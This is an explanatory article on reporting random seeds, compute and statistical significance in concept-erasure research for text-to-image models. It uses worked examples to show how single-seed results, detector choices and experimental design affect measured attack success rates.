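# Reporting compute, random seeds and statistical significance in image-generation safety research

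## What an image-safety experiment measures

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. Most of the research discussed here uses Stable Diffusion, a family of models that anyone can download. Its developers trained it on images from the web, and it can produce nudity or imitate an artist's style, sometimes from prompts that ask for neither. Researchers have proposed many ways to change such a model to prevent this. To test a change, they generate a batch of images and report the percentage that still show the unwanted content.

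In a hypothetical experiment, a team edits Stable Diffusion to stop it from generating nudity. The team writes 100 prompts and runs each with the same 5 random seeds, which gives 500 images. A detector flags 20 of them as unsafe, so the team reports that 4% of images were unsafe after the edit.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. Sampling starts from an array of random numbers drawn from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In Stable Diffusion this array is a latent, a compressed representation of an image. A text encoder turns the prompt into numbers. A neural network called the denoiser takes in the latent, the encoded prompt and the step number, and predicts the noise in the latent. The sampler uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner latent and feeds it back to the denoiser. After a few dozen rounds, a decoder expands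 the final latent into pixels.

One common sampler is DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit models). Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, a benchmark for edited image models, write its step from latent $x_t$ to the next latent $x_{t-1}$ as

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}{\bar\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\epsilon\right) + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat\epsilon$$

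Here $\hat\epsilon$ is the denoiser's prediction and $\bar\alpha_t$ comes from a fixed schedule that sets how much noise should remain at step $t$. The first term subtracts the predicted noise and rescales what is left. The second adds back a smaller amount of the same predicted noise. Nothing in the formula is random, so the process is deterministic once the starting noise is set. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, write the whole process as $x = G_\theta(z_T, q)$, where $x$ is the image, $z_T$ is the starting noise, $q$ is the prompt and $\theta$ is the model's weights.

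The generation seed is the number that fixes $z_T$. Some samplers also draw fresh noise at every step, and the seed fixes those draws too. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024), a large study of seeds, tested which draws matter by starting a 40-step run with one seed and switching to another early, midway or late. The switch made no visible difference, so the starting noise had determined the content. However, the test used DDIM, which in the form above draws no noise after the start, so the result may not apply to samplers that draw noise at every step.

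Some effects of the starting noise persist when the prompt changes. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes colour palette, pose and layout carrying over between images of a lion and a cat made from the same seed. When a team compares two models, using the same prompt and seed gives both models the same starting noise, so any difference between the two images comes from the models. A unit is one prompt paired with one generation seed, and each unit yields one image per model. The example has 500 units.

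Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to the Diffusers software library, tells users to hold the seed fixed by re-seeding before every image, because a random number generator advances each time a program draws from it. If the team sets seed 0 once and then loops over its prompts, only the first image starts from seed 0's noise. Even with correct seeding, PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), the notes for the software Diffusers runs on, does not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. A seed is therefore useful to other researchers only if the software version and hardware are reported with it.

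### Erasing a concept and counting what remains

Concept erasure means changing a model so that it no longer generates a chosen concept, such as nudity. Some methods retrain part of the network to steer away from the concept. Others map the concept to a harmless substitute, such as "weapon" to "tool", or compute new weights directly from a formula. Still others leave the weights unchanged. *CE-SDWV* (Tu, Feng and colleagues, 2025), for example, removes the concept from the encoded prompt before the denoiser receives it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* that it is still unclear how much of the concept any of these methods removes from the model. Experiments measure only whether the concept appears in the images.

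A detector makes that observation. For nudity the usual choice is NudeNet, a small classifier that looks for exposed body parts and gives each one it finds a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researcher picks a cutoff, and an image with a score above it counts as positive. Write $s(x_i)$ for the highest relevant score on image $i$, and $c$ for the cutoff. Each unit then gets a value $y_i$, which is 1 if $s(x_i) > c$ and 0 otherwise. The attack success rate (ASR) is the mean of these zeros and ones:

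$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

In the example, $N = 500$ and twenty of the values are 1, so the ASR is 20/500, or 4%. The name comes from experiments in which an adversary searches for inputs that bring the concept back, but the calculation is the same without an adversary. Weng and colleagues call this mean the Concept Reproduction Rate. Li and colleagues also report one minus the mean, which they call the erasure rate.

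The formula leaves two choices open. One is what to score as zero or one, such as each image or each prompt. *EGLOCE* (2026) defines ASR as the fraction of adversarial prompts that still produce nude content. Suppose the team in the example counted a prompt as a success if the detector flagged any of its five images. If the 20 flagged images came from 20 different prompts, the ASR would be 20%. If they came from four prompts, with all five images flagged for each, it would be 4%. Tu and colleagues instead report the number of exposed body parts that NudeNet found across 4,703 prompts. One image can contain several, so that count can't be converted into a share of images.

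Experimenters also choose what counts as nudity. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) flags an image when any body-part class scores above 0.45. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) uses a cutoff of 0.6 and counts exposed feet, armpits and bellies. In Tu and colleagues' table, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 743 detections, and 381 of them are armpits, bellies or feet. An erasure method could therefore halve the count just by covering those body parts.

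The detector also makes mistakes. *TEA* (2026), which tests an erasure method on the newer model FLUX.1-dev, shows images that NudeNet scored as successful attacks and calls them false positives. It suggests that photorealistic skin may set off a body-part detector more easily, but keeps NudeNet for its main results so that readers can compare them with earlier work. In *VisualErase* (2026), the edited model has an ASR of 19.5% under one attack and 30.5% under another, as judged by NudeNet at 0.45. Both figures fall to zero under a stricter test that requires recognisable anatomy. The zeros may be too low, since the paper designed this test to avoid false alarms, and such tests tend to miss real cases. Still, both tests judged the same images, so the choice of test alone changed the ASR by up to 30.5 percentage points.

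### Where chance enters

Six things could have come out differently in the example without any change to the erasure method.

| Source of chance | What it affects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training seed | The original model's starting weights, the order of its training data | One value: the team downloaded a finished model |
| Edit seed | Random draws inside the erasure procedure | One value: the team ran the edit once |
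| Generation seed | The starting noise of each image | Five values for every prompt |
| Choice of prompts | Which requests stand in for all that users might type | One list of 100 |
| Detector error | Which images the detector wrongly flags or misses | One detector, one cutoff |
| Human raters | Who judges an image, and how strictly | None: the detector judged alone |

In a single run, one detector scores one edit of one model on one list of prompts, so the generation seed is the only source in the table that varies. If the team had used the same seed for every prompt, the seed would not have varied either.

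The training seed and the edit seed are easy to confuse. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) separate them in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, which studies removing data from trained models, mostly image classifiers, and calls the edit seed the "unlearning seed". They report that researchers in that field commonly repeat the edit with several edit seeds but always start from the same trained model. Some edit methods are deterministic, so ten edit seeds produce ten identical edited models. Retraining Stable Diffusion from scratch is too expensive for nearly everyone, so most image-safety results come from one particular set of original weights.

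Prompts are also a sample, though people rarely treat them as one. When every team uses the same public list, their results are easier to compare, but the same accidental choices of wording affect all of them.

Unlike the other sources, detector error does not average out with repetition. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 2% of clean images and misses 10% of nude ones. A true rate of about 2.3% would then produce the observed 4%, and about half of the 20 flags would be false. Testing 50,000 images instead of 500 would only give a more precise estimate of the same 4%. To address this, *Localized Concept Erasure* adds a multimodal language model as a second judge, and other teams use human raters. Both make errors of their own, and human raters may disagree about the same picture.

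### Four statistical terms

The 20 flagged images can be split by generation seed. If seed 0 gave 2 flags in its 100 images and the other four seeds gave 3, 4, 5 and 6 in theirs, the five flag rates range from 2% to 6%, with a mean of 4%.

The **standard deviation** describes how far single results lie from their mean. For these five rates it is 1.6 percentage points. Running the 100 prompts with a sixth seed could easily give a rate one or two points away from 4%.

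The **standard error** describes how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, here 1.6/√5, or 0.7 points. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) notes that the standard error is always smaller than the standard deviation, and that some authors choose it to make their data look less variable. Readers can't interpret a table entry of "4.0 ± 0.7" unless the paper states whether 0.7 is the standard deviation or the standard error.

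The same 20 flags also give an image-level standard error. The standard deviation of zeros and ones with mean $p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.196 for $p = 0.04$. Dividing by √500, which treats the 500 images as independent, gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. If the flags had instead come from four prompts, with all five images of each flagged, each prompt's images would form a cluster, a group of units that tend to agree. The team would in effect have 100 observations, and the standard error would be 0.196/√100, or 2 percentage points.

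A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate, extending roughly two standard errors either side at the usual 95% level. With 500 independent images, it runs from 2.2% to 5.8% (better formulas exist for rates this close to zero). Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that if researchers kept computing such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them would, on average, contain the true value, and that this is not a property of any single interval. In the example, the true value is the rate at which this one edited model triggers this one detector on prompts like these. The interval does not indicate what a second run of the edit would have produced.

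The **p-value** here is the probability of a result at least as far below the test hypothesis's prediction as the one observed, if that hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were correct. Suppose a customer will accept any flag rate below 6%, and the team wants evidence that its model qualifies. The team tests the hypothesis that the true rate is exactly 6%, which predicts 30 flags in 500 images. It observed 20, so the p-value is the probability of 20 or fewer flags, which is about 0.03 if the images are independent. Many fields call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05.

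The p-value of 0.03 is calculated on the assumption that the true rate is 6%, so it is neither the probability that the rate is 6% nor the probability that luck alone produced the result. It also doesn't measure how far below 6% the model's rate is, or whether the gap matters. A small p-value doesn't show which assumption failed. Greenland and colleagues stress that it tests all of them together, including the assumption that nobody picked this analysis because it came out well. If the 20 flags come from only four prompts, the team has 4 flagged out of 100 independent observations rather than 20 out of 500, and the p-value rises from 0.03 to 0.28, even though the images and the 4% rate are the same. Even a p-value of 0.28 would not show that the rate is 6%, because the matching interval runs from roughly 0% to 8%, which includes rates far below 6% as well as rates above it.

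Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found these misreadings in every group, including statisticians and people who teach statistical methods. Presenting an estimate with an interval instead of a p-value reduced some of the errors but left many, so there is a modest reason to put the interval first.

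### What a reader should be able to answer

Readers of an experiment should be able to tell what the researchers varied, how many times they varied it, what the error bar covers, and how much compute the work took. In the invented experiment, the team made a single edit and tested the edited model on 100 prompts, with 5 generation seeds per prompt. The error bar covers only the sampling of images from that model. At 50 denoising steps per image, the test took 25,000 steps, not counting the compute for the edit itself.

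Published papers tend to report some of these details and omit others. For their experiments on erasing objects and styles, Tu and colleagues list their five generation seeds (188, 288, 588, 688 and 888). They name their graphics card, an RTX 4090, and report that erasing one concept takes 28 seconds, compared with 6,163 seconds for an older method. They took the older method's time from a benchmark's published results, so the two timings may come from different machines. They report the accuracy figures beside these timings as averages without a measure of spread, so readers can't tell how much accuracy varied across the five seeds.

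## Why a result from one seed misleads

The team in the example edited its model once and measured an ASR of 4%. A different edit seed could have produced a slightly different model with a different ASR, and the team doesn't know how much the ASR varies between seeds. Until it knows, it can't tell whether a competing method that scores 9% is worse or had an unlucky seed.

### What luck alone can do

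Suppose two erasure methods are equally good. Each has an average ASR of 20%, and single runs of either scatter around that average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A team runs each method once and subtracts one result from the other. The variances of the two results add, so the difference $D$ has a standard deviation of √(3² + 3²), or 4.2 points. The chance of a gap of 5 points or more, in either direction, is

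$$P(|D| \ge 5) = 2\left(1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{3\sqrt{2}}\right)\right) \approx 0.24$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. About one comparison in four would therefore show a gap of at least 5 points between two methods that don't differ at all.

Running more seeds makes the reported result more misleading if the team reports only the best one. The expected gap between the best run and the average grows with the number of runs, from about 0.56 standard deviations for two runs to 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. With a standard deviation of 3 points, a method that averages 20% would be reported at about 16.5% after five runs and 15.4% after ten. If an equally good competing method gets only one run, the method with five runs will have the lower rate five times out of six, because each of the six results is equally likely to be the lowest. A team can select the best run without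 intending to cheat, for example by rerunning an edit because the first attempt "didn't work" and keeping the second.

### Eleven edits of one model, or one edit of eleven models

In practice, the team wouldn't know that the standard deviation is 3 points and would have to estimate it, usually by repeating the edit. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, tested whether that works when the edit removes training data from a model. They compared two designs that each give eleven results. The common design trains one model and runs the removal eleven times, with a different edit seed each time. The alternative trains eleven models, each from a different training seed, and runs the removal once on each.

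Their main experiments used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and on CIFAR-20 (the same photographs grouped into 20 broader classes). The removal methods had to make the model forget a whole class or, in a third setting, one subclass such as "sea". Three of the five methods (Random Labels, UNSIR and Bad Teacher) use random numbers, while SSD and LFSSD are deterministic. For each result, the experimenters recorded accuracy on the data to be forgotten and on the remaining data.

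They compared the designs using the 2-Wasserstein distance. For two lists of eleven results, this means sorting both lists, pairing the results in order, and taking the root mean square of the gaps. A large distance means that the common design produced a different distribution of results from the one produced by eleven separately trained models. SSD and LFSSD stood out because they produced eleven identical results when they started from one model, but widely scattered results when they started from eleven.

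The paper explains this with a standard identity. Let $Z$ be the measured result, such as accuracy on the forgotten class, and let $S$ be the training seed. Then

$$\operatorname{var}[Z] = \operatorname{var}[E(Z \mid S)] + E[\operatorname{var}(Z \mid S)]$$

The first term is the variance between starting models, after averaging over the edits of each. The second is the variance between edits of the same model, averaged over starting models. Repeating the edit on one model estimates only $\operatorname{var}(Z \mid S = s_1)$, the variance for the particular seed $s_1$ that the team happened to use. (The sentence after the equation in the paper says that the recommended design neglects the first term, but the equation shows that the common design does.)

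Invented numbers make the terms easier to see. Suppose there are only three possible starting models, and each has two equally likely edits.

| Starting model | ASR after each edit | Mean | Variance between edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2%, 4% | 3% | 1 |
| 2 | 5%, 7% | 6% | 1 |
| 3 | 3%, 15% | 9% | 36 |

The three means have a variance of 6, and the variances between edits average 12.7. These add up to 18.7, the variance of all six results, which gives a standard deviation of 4.3 points. A team that started from model 1 would measure a standard deviation of 1 point and think the method far more reliable than it is, while a team that started from model 3 would measure 6 points and overstate the spread. The common design therefore gives an error bar that is too small on average, though not every time, because the variance it measures averages 12.7 and leaves out the variance between the means.

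For a deterministic method, the second term is zero for every starting model, so all the variance comes from the first term and repeating the edit can't reveal it. If a deterministic method gave the three means in the table, every team would measure zero spread, even though the standard deviation across starting models would be 2.4 points.

Determinism explains the zero, but not why SSD and LFSSD vary so much across training seeds. Lanyon and colleagues demonstrate this sensitivity without giving a cause. One possible explanation is that the three random methods train the model further, which pulls different starting models towards similar behaviour, while SSD and LFSSD work without retraining and so keep the differences between them.

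A second set of experiments covered federated learning to rank, in which several clients jointly train a model that orders search results. The experiments used fine-tuning, Gradient Ascent, FedRemove and FedEraser to undo the influence of malicious clients, with ten seeds per design. The paper reports that the problem extends to this task.

The study ran each design only once per dataset and model. Any two batches of eleven results differ somewhat by chance, so the exact distances are uncertain, but the contrast between zero spread and wide spread for SSD and LFSSD is hard to attribute to chance. The paper's image experiments all involved classification, not generation, so applying its results to concept erasure is an argument by analogy. The analogy is closest for erasure methods that compute new weights from a formula, because these methods, like SSD and LFSSD, return the same edited model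 every time.

### Evidence from language models and agents

Concern about single-seed results is older than image generators. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same algorithm that differed only in their seeds, and got visibly different average learning curves. Picard (2021) found a gap of 1.82 percentage points between the best and worst seeds on an image-classification test. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* cites this figure as its inspiration. A gap between best and worst widens as more seeds are tried, so it doesn't measure typical spread. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) studied the effects of the choice of data and training settings as well as initialisation.

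Much larger studies of run-to-run variation now exist for language models. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that use software tools to fix bugs. It combined three models, two programs for connecting a model to its tools, and two settings of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times on the same 500 tasks, for 60,000 attempts in all. Within a combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. A claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points, with one run on each side, could therefore be due to chance alone.

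Runs still differed at temperature zero, which should in theory make them identical, partly because rounding and the way servers batch requests change the calculations slightly. For example, two runs of the same model at this setting produced the same first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then differed in wording. One run searched a single file and failed the task, while the other searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Average scores also don't show how inconsistent an agent is on individual tasks. One model solved 34.4% of tasks in a single try on average, but 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% in all five.

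The agent experiments reran finished models, whereas Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) repeated the training step. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, they fine-tuned existing language models to reason in Greek and retrained one configuration three times with different seeds. Each run started from the same downloaded model, so this seed corresponds to an edit seed in concept erasure. The three accuracy scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or training recipe they had measured until then, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

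The paper puts the sampling error (the uncertainty from testing on one particular set of questions) at ±3.4 points and describes training variance as roughly twice as large, without specifying whether that compares standard deviations or ranges. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the matching margin for a single training run would be about ±8.6, or 2.5 times as wide. Three runs are too few to determine the ratio, since by the paper's own calculation the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points. The paper also notes that two runs scored close together and one collapsed, which looks more like an occasional failure than a normal distribution. If so, a single run would usually look fine but occasionally be badly off. Other measurements varied little between runs. All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words, so a team has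 to check seed sensitivity separately for each quantity it reports.

Safety scores for language models can vary by similar amounts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models on the same data with different seeds, and in the most extreme case the harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the seed. That gap reflects randomness in both the training and the model's answers. Every fine-tuned model was more harmful than its base model, so the direction of the effect was consistent although its size varied. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which did no retraining, found that judging a model's refusal from one response agreed with the verdict from several responses 92.5% of the time, falling to 90.3% at the highest temperature tested.

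### Image generators

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for image safety. The study trained text-to-image models from scratch on datasets containing different shares of unsafe images. For each of two datasets, one with no images flagged as unsafe and one with 1.2% flagged, it trained five models with different training seeds. Every model generated 10,000 images with each of five generation seeds, which gave 25 unsafe rates per dataset. The rates ranged from 20.6% to 22.9% for models trained on the 1.2% data, but from 11.4% to 20.1% for models trained on the clean data. The paper attributes 55% of the variance among the clean-data models to the training seed and 23% to the generation seed.

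For both datasets, the published table lists the same five rates, in the same order, for training seed 42 and generation seed 42. That is very unlikely to happen by chance and suggests a copying error. Without that row and column, 16 rates per dataset remain and the pattern still holds. The four remaining clean-data models average 15.3%, 19.0%, 18.3% and 19.3%. A team that used just one training seed and one generation seed for both datasets would always have found that the unsafe data raised the rate, but the increase could have been as small as 2.0 points or as large as 8.5, depending on the seeds.

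The paper's 95% intervals for the two averages, 16.7% to 18.8% and 21.5% to 22.1%, appear to be calculated as if all 25 rates were independent. An interval based on the five clean-data models would be roughly 15% to 20%, much wider but still below the other dataset's rates. In a separate round of training, two seeds gave clean-data rates of 15.62% and 15.60%, so anyone who had run only those two would have concluded that the training seed hardly matters.

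Friedrich and colleagues also used one clean-data model to generate 16 images with different seeds for each of 256 prompts. All 16 images were safe for 57% of the prompts and unsafe for 2%. The other 40% gave unsafe images with only some seeds. Given the overall unsafe rate of 15.6%, those prompts must have produced an unsafe image about one time in three. A test with one image per prompt would record about two-thirds of these mixed prompts as safe.

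Erasure methods can have the same weakness. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) proposes a method meant to hold up across different starting noise, and shows images in which earlier methods often leave traces of the erased concept. These images are selected examples, so they don't indicate how common the failures are.

### Why a clean sample does not show that a concept is gone

If one starting noise in a thousand brings an erased concept back, a test of 500 images will miss it about 61% of the time. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, CVPR 2025) worked backwards from pictures that show the concept to find starting noise from which the edited model would reproduce them, rather than drawing seeds at random.

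They applied this to nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and six concepts: nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench (a fish), though not every method covered every concept. In every edited model they tested, they found starting noise that recovered the erased images with good fidelity. For a sample of pictures, they also found at least ten clearly different starting noises that led to nearly the same picture.

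An extensive search might find an unusual input that produces almost any picture, so the study also measured how likely the recovered noise was. Its score is the distance between ordinary random noise and the noise recovered for pictures of the erased concept, divided by the same distance for unrelated pictures. A score of 1 means that the noise for the erased concept is about as likely as the noise for unrelated pictures, and a high score means that it is much less likely. The highest score in the main experiment was 2.49, for one method of erasing parachutes, and many edited models scored about the same as the unedited one.

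"Likely" in this comparison means about as likely as the noise recovered for ordinary pictures, not that a random seed would often produce such noise. In the paper's example of a model with nudity erased, the recovered noise is more than ten standard deviations from typical random noise on the likelihood measure, and so is the noise recovered for unrelated pictures. The experiment therefore doesn't estimate how often an ordinary user would see the concept return. The search also needs full access to the model's weights, and it can partly rebuild even a scrambled picture of a church, so some of its success may come from the power of the search itself. The experiment does show that the edited models can still draw the erased concepts. A test on random seeds can't rule this out, because it can only show that the concept is rare under those conditions.

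### Whether a large test averages the luck away

One objection is that image-safety tests are large, so lucky and unlucky seeds should cancel out over thousands of images. *VisualPrompter* (2025), which rewrites prompts to improve the resulting images, offers some support for this. It repeated its evaluation of two image generators with five seeds, found only minimal changes in the scores, and called the seed's influence statistically negligible.

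Testing more images mostly removes the noise from generation seeds, but it doesn't reduce the variation between edited models. Suppose a team makes one edit, and different edits of the same kind vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. At a rate of 4%, testing 500 independent images adds a standard error of 0.9 points, so the total uncertainty about how well the method works in general is √(3² + 0.9²), or about 3.1 points. Testing 50,000 images cuts the standard error to 0.09 points, but the total is still about 3.0. The larger test measures this one edited model much more precisely but adds almost no information about how the next one would perform. *SHARD* (2026), a safety-training method for language models, was not retrained with several seeds because its developers lacked the resources. They instead resampled the outputs of one trained version five times, and they state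 that this is no substitute for retraining.

Generating many images averages out the effect of noise only if the images use different noise. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* generated images from the same prompts with 1,024 seeds, reusing each seed for every prompt. It then scored 10,000 images per seed with FID, a measure of how far a batch of generated images is from real photographs, where lower is better. The best seed scored 21.60 and the worst 31.97. Seeds that did well on one set of 10,000 prompts also tended to do well on another, so the differences weren't due to the choice of prompts. Some seeds repeatedly produced greyscale images, and others added borders.

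The table in *No Safe Dose* suggests that the seed may affect safety results as well as FID, which measures image quality. Generation seed 314 gave the highest average unsafe rate for both datasets, with or without the suspect figures. A team that uses seed 0 for every prompt may have thousands of images from only one draw of the noise. Tu and colleagues instead use the seed that the benchmark dataset supplies for each sample. Teams that follow this convention all use the same noise, so agreement between their papers is weaker evidence than it looks.

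Whether testing a single edit is enough depends on the claim. A company that releases one edited model needs to know how that model behaves, which a large test can show. A paper that says one erasure method is safer than another has to repeat the edit, because its claim covers edits nobody has run yet. A few repeats can be enough when the gap is large. *DACE* (2026), which presents another safety-training method for language models, used three training seeds and found that its main safety gains were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between seeds. It attributed its small differences from a competing method on two other measures to seed noise. However, it repeated the training for only one of its three models, and most of its tables come from single runs.

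## Choosing which seeds to vary and how many runs to make

A team should write down its claim before it picks any seeds. The claim may be about one checkpoint (one saved set of model weights), such as "the edited model we are releasing produces nudity on 4% of these requests", or about the method, such as "this edit brings the rate down to about 4%". It may also cover only the 100 prompts on the team's list or all the requests that the list represents.

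An experiment has to vary whatever its claim generalises over. New generation seeds are enough if the claim is about one checkpoint, but a claim about a method also requires new edit seeds. To claim that the method works on image generators in general, a team also has to test it on several original models, which in practice means different published ones.

Some methods have no edit seed because they leave the model's weights unchanged. One is EBSG, which steers each image away from unsafe content during denoising. Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) present it in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, where they tested it on three base models with the same 420 prompts. The safety rate, which is the share of images that a vision-language model judged safe or only partly unsafe, averaged 73.6% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 65.0% on Stable Diffusion 3 and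 80.5% on FLUX.1-dev. The gain over the unprotected model ranged from 24 to 39 percentage points, so a result from one base model would have been a poor guide to the size of the gain on another. Kil and colleagues also tuned the settings separately for each model, so the figures reflect both the method and its tuning.

### Dividing a fixed number of images

Suppose a team makes $T$ edited checkpoints and runs the same $P$ prompts on each. For every prompt and checkpoint it draws $G$ images, each from a new generation seed. The variance of the overall mean is

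$$\operatorname{var}(\bar y) = \frac{a}{T} + \frac{b}{P} + \frac{c}{TPG}$$

$a$ is the variance between checkpoints, $b$ is the variance between prompts, and $c$ is the variance between images that one checkpoint makes from one prompt. An edit that turns out badly by chance affects every image from its checkpoint, so only more checkpoints can reduce $a/T$. A prompt that tends to produce nudity does so with many seeds, so only more prompts can reduce $b/P$. Extra seeds reduce only $c/(TPG)$.

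Take standard deviations of 3 points between checkpoints, 30 between prompts and 35 between images. These are invented, and they describe a weaker edit than one with a 4% rate. When every image scores 0 or 1, the three variances must add up to $p(1-p)$, which happens here at a rate of about 31%. With 100 prompts, one checkpoint and 10 seeds per prompt, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{9}{1} + \frac{900}{100} + \frac{1225}{1000}} \approx 4.4 \text{ points}$$

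With one checkpoint, increasing the seeds per prompt from 10 to 100 takes ten times as many images and lowers the standard error only to 4.3. Using five checkpoints with 2 seeds per prompt lowers it to 3.5 and takes 1,000 images, the same number as one checkpoint with 10 seeds.

The best design depends on the claim. The $a/T$ term drops out of the formula if the claim is only about one checkpoint, and the $b/P$ term drops out if the claim is only about the listed prompts.

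| Standard error, in points, for a claim about | 1 checkpoint, 10 seeds | 1 checkpoint, 100 seeds | 5 checkpoints, 2 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint, these prompts | 1.1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| This checkpoint, prompts like these | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| The method, these prompts | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| The method, prompts like these | 4.4 | 4.3 | 3.5 |

The five-checkpoint design is the worst for claims about one checkpoint, because only 200 of its 1,000 images come from that checkpoint. A company testing the model it will release should generate all its images with that model.

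A team with one checkpoint can't estimate $a$. It will calculate a standard error of 3.2 points from its images, and it won't be able to tell from the data that the correct standard error for a claim about the method is 4.4 points.

In the five-checkpoint design, the prompts account for 9 of the remaining 12 units of variance. If the team doubles its list to 200 prompts and draws one image per prompt from each checkpoint, it still makes 1,000 images, but the standard error falls to 2.7. The new prompts need to differ substantially from the old ones, because a hundred light rewordings would add very little information.

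### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out interactions between checkpoint and prompt. For example, one edit may fail on beach scenes and another on portraits. These interactions add a term $d/(TP)$, where $d$ is their variance. If their standard deviation were 15 points, the standard error would rise from 4.4 to 4.6 with one checkpoint and stay at about 3.5 with five. Leaving the term out therefore understates the standard error mainly for designs with a single checkpoint.

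The formula also assumes independent generation seeds, but teams often reuse the same seeds for every checkpoint. In the worst case, all five checkpoints would respond identically to the same starting noise, so the 1,000 images would contain only 200 independent draws and the standard error would be 4.1 instead of 3.5. Giving each checkpoint its own seeds avoids this. A team can still pair two methods by using one set of seeds for the first edit of each method, a different set for the second edit of each, and so on.

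Edits cost computing time as well as images do. For a fixed list of prompts, the most efficient number of images per checkpoint is roughly

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c}{a}\cdot\frac{e}{g}}$$

where $e$ is the cost of one edit and $g$ is the cost of one image. Kil and colleagues measured 2.63 seconds per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 on an RTX 3090 graphics card. With the variances above, an edit that takes 28 seconds gives $m \approx 38$. That is fewer images than there are prompts, so the team should draw one image per prompt and spend the rest of its time on more edits. An edit that takes 6,163 seconds, the time that Tu and colleagues list for an older method called ESD, gives $m \approx 565$, or five to six images per prompt. (The timings come from different machines, so the ratio is rough.)

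Repeating the slow edit is still worthwhile. In about ten and a half hours on one card, the team could make five edits and draw five images per prompt from each, for a standard error of 3.4 points. Making a single edit and drawing 118 images per prompt would take the same time but give a standard error of 4.3 points.

A small pilot can supply rough values for $a$, $b$ and $c$. The team makes a few edits and draws at least two images per prompt from each. The variance among images from the same prompt and checkpoint estimates $c$. The variance of the checkpoint averages estimates $a + c/(PG)$, and the variance of the prompt averages estimates $b + c/(TG)$, so subtracting the $c$ term from each gives estimates of $a$ and $b$. An estimate of $a$ from three edits will be very imprecise, but better than assuming zero. The team should then fix the numbers of edits, prompts and seeds before the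 main experiment, because adding seeds until the result looks good is a form of choosing the best run.

### How much a few runs reveal

The standard errors above treat the variances as known. In practice, a team has to estimate the standard deviation $s$ from the results of its $n$ edits, and that estimate is uncertain. A t-interval accounts for this uncertainty and extends from $\bar y - t\,s/\sqrt n$ to $\bar y + t\,s/\sqrt n$. For a 95% interval, the multiplier $t$ is 4.30 when $n = 3$ and falls towards 1.96 as $n$ grows.

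| Runs | Half-width of 95% interval | Half-width if $s$ is 3 points | 95% range for the true standard deviation if $s$ is 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 $s$ | 7.5 points | 1.6 to 18.9 |
| 5 | 1.24 $s$ | 3.7 points | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 10 | 0.72 $s$ | 2.1 points | 2.1 to 5.5 |

With two runs, the confidence interval has a half-width of nine standard deviations, which is too wide for almost any purpose. Three runs reduce the half-width to 2.48 standard deviations, and five runs halve that, so the fourth and fifth runs are worth making. Five is a reasonable minimum for a claim about a method, although three can be enough when the effect is much larger than 2.48 standard deviations.

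Researchers with three runs sometimes still use 1.96 as the multiplier. If the results follow a bell curve, their "95%" interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time. The "mean ± standard deviation" often reported in tables, read as an interval, contains it 77% of the time. The t-interval also assumes a bell curve, so it can fail badly for a method that usually works but occasionally collapses.

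If every checkpoint gets the same prompts, an unlucky choice of prompts shifts all the results together and doesn't show up in $s$. The interval then applies only to the method's performance on those prompts.

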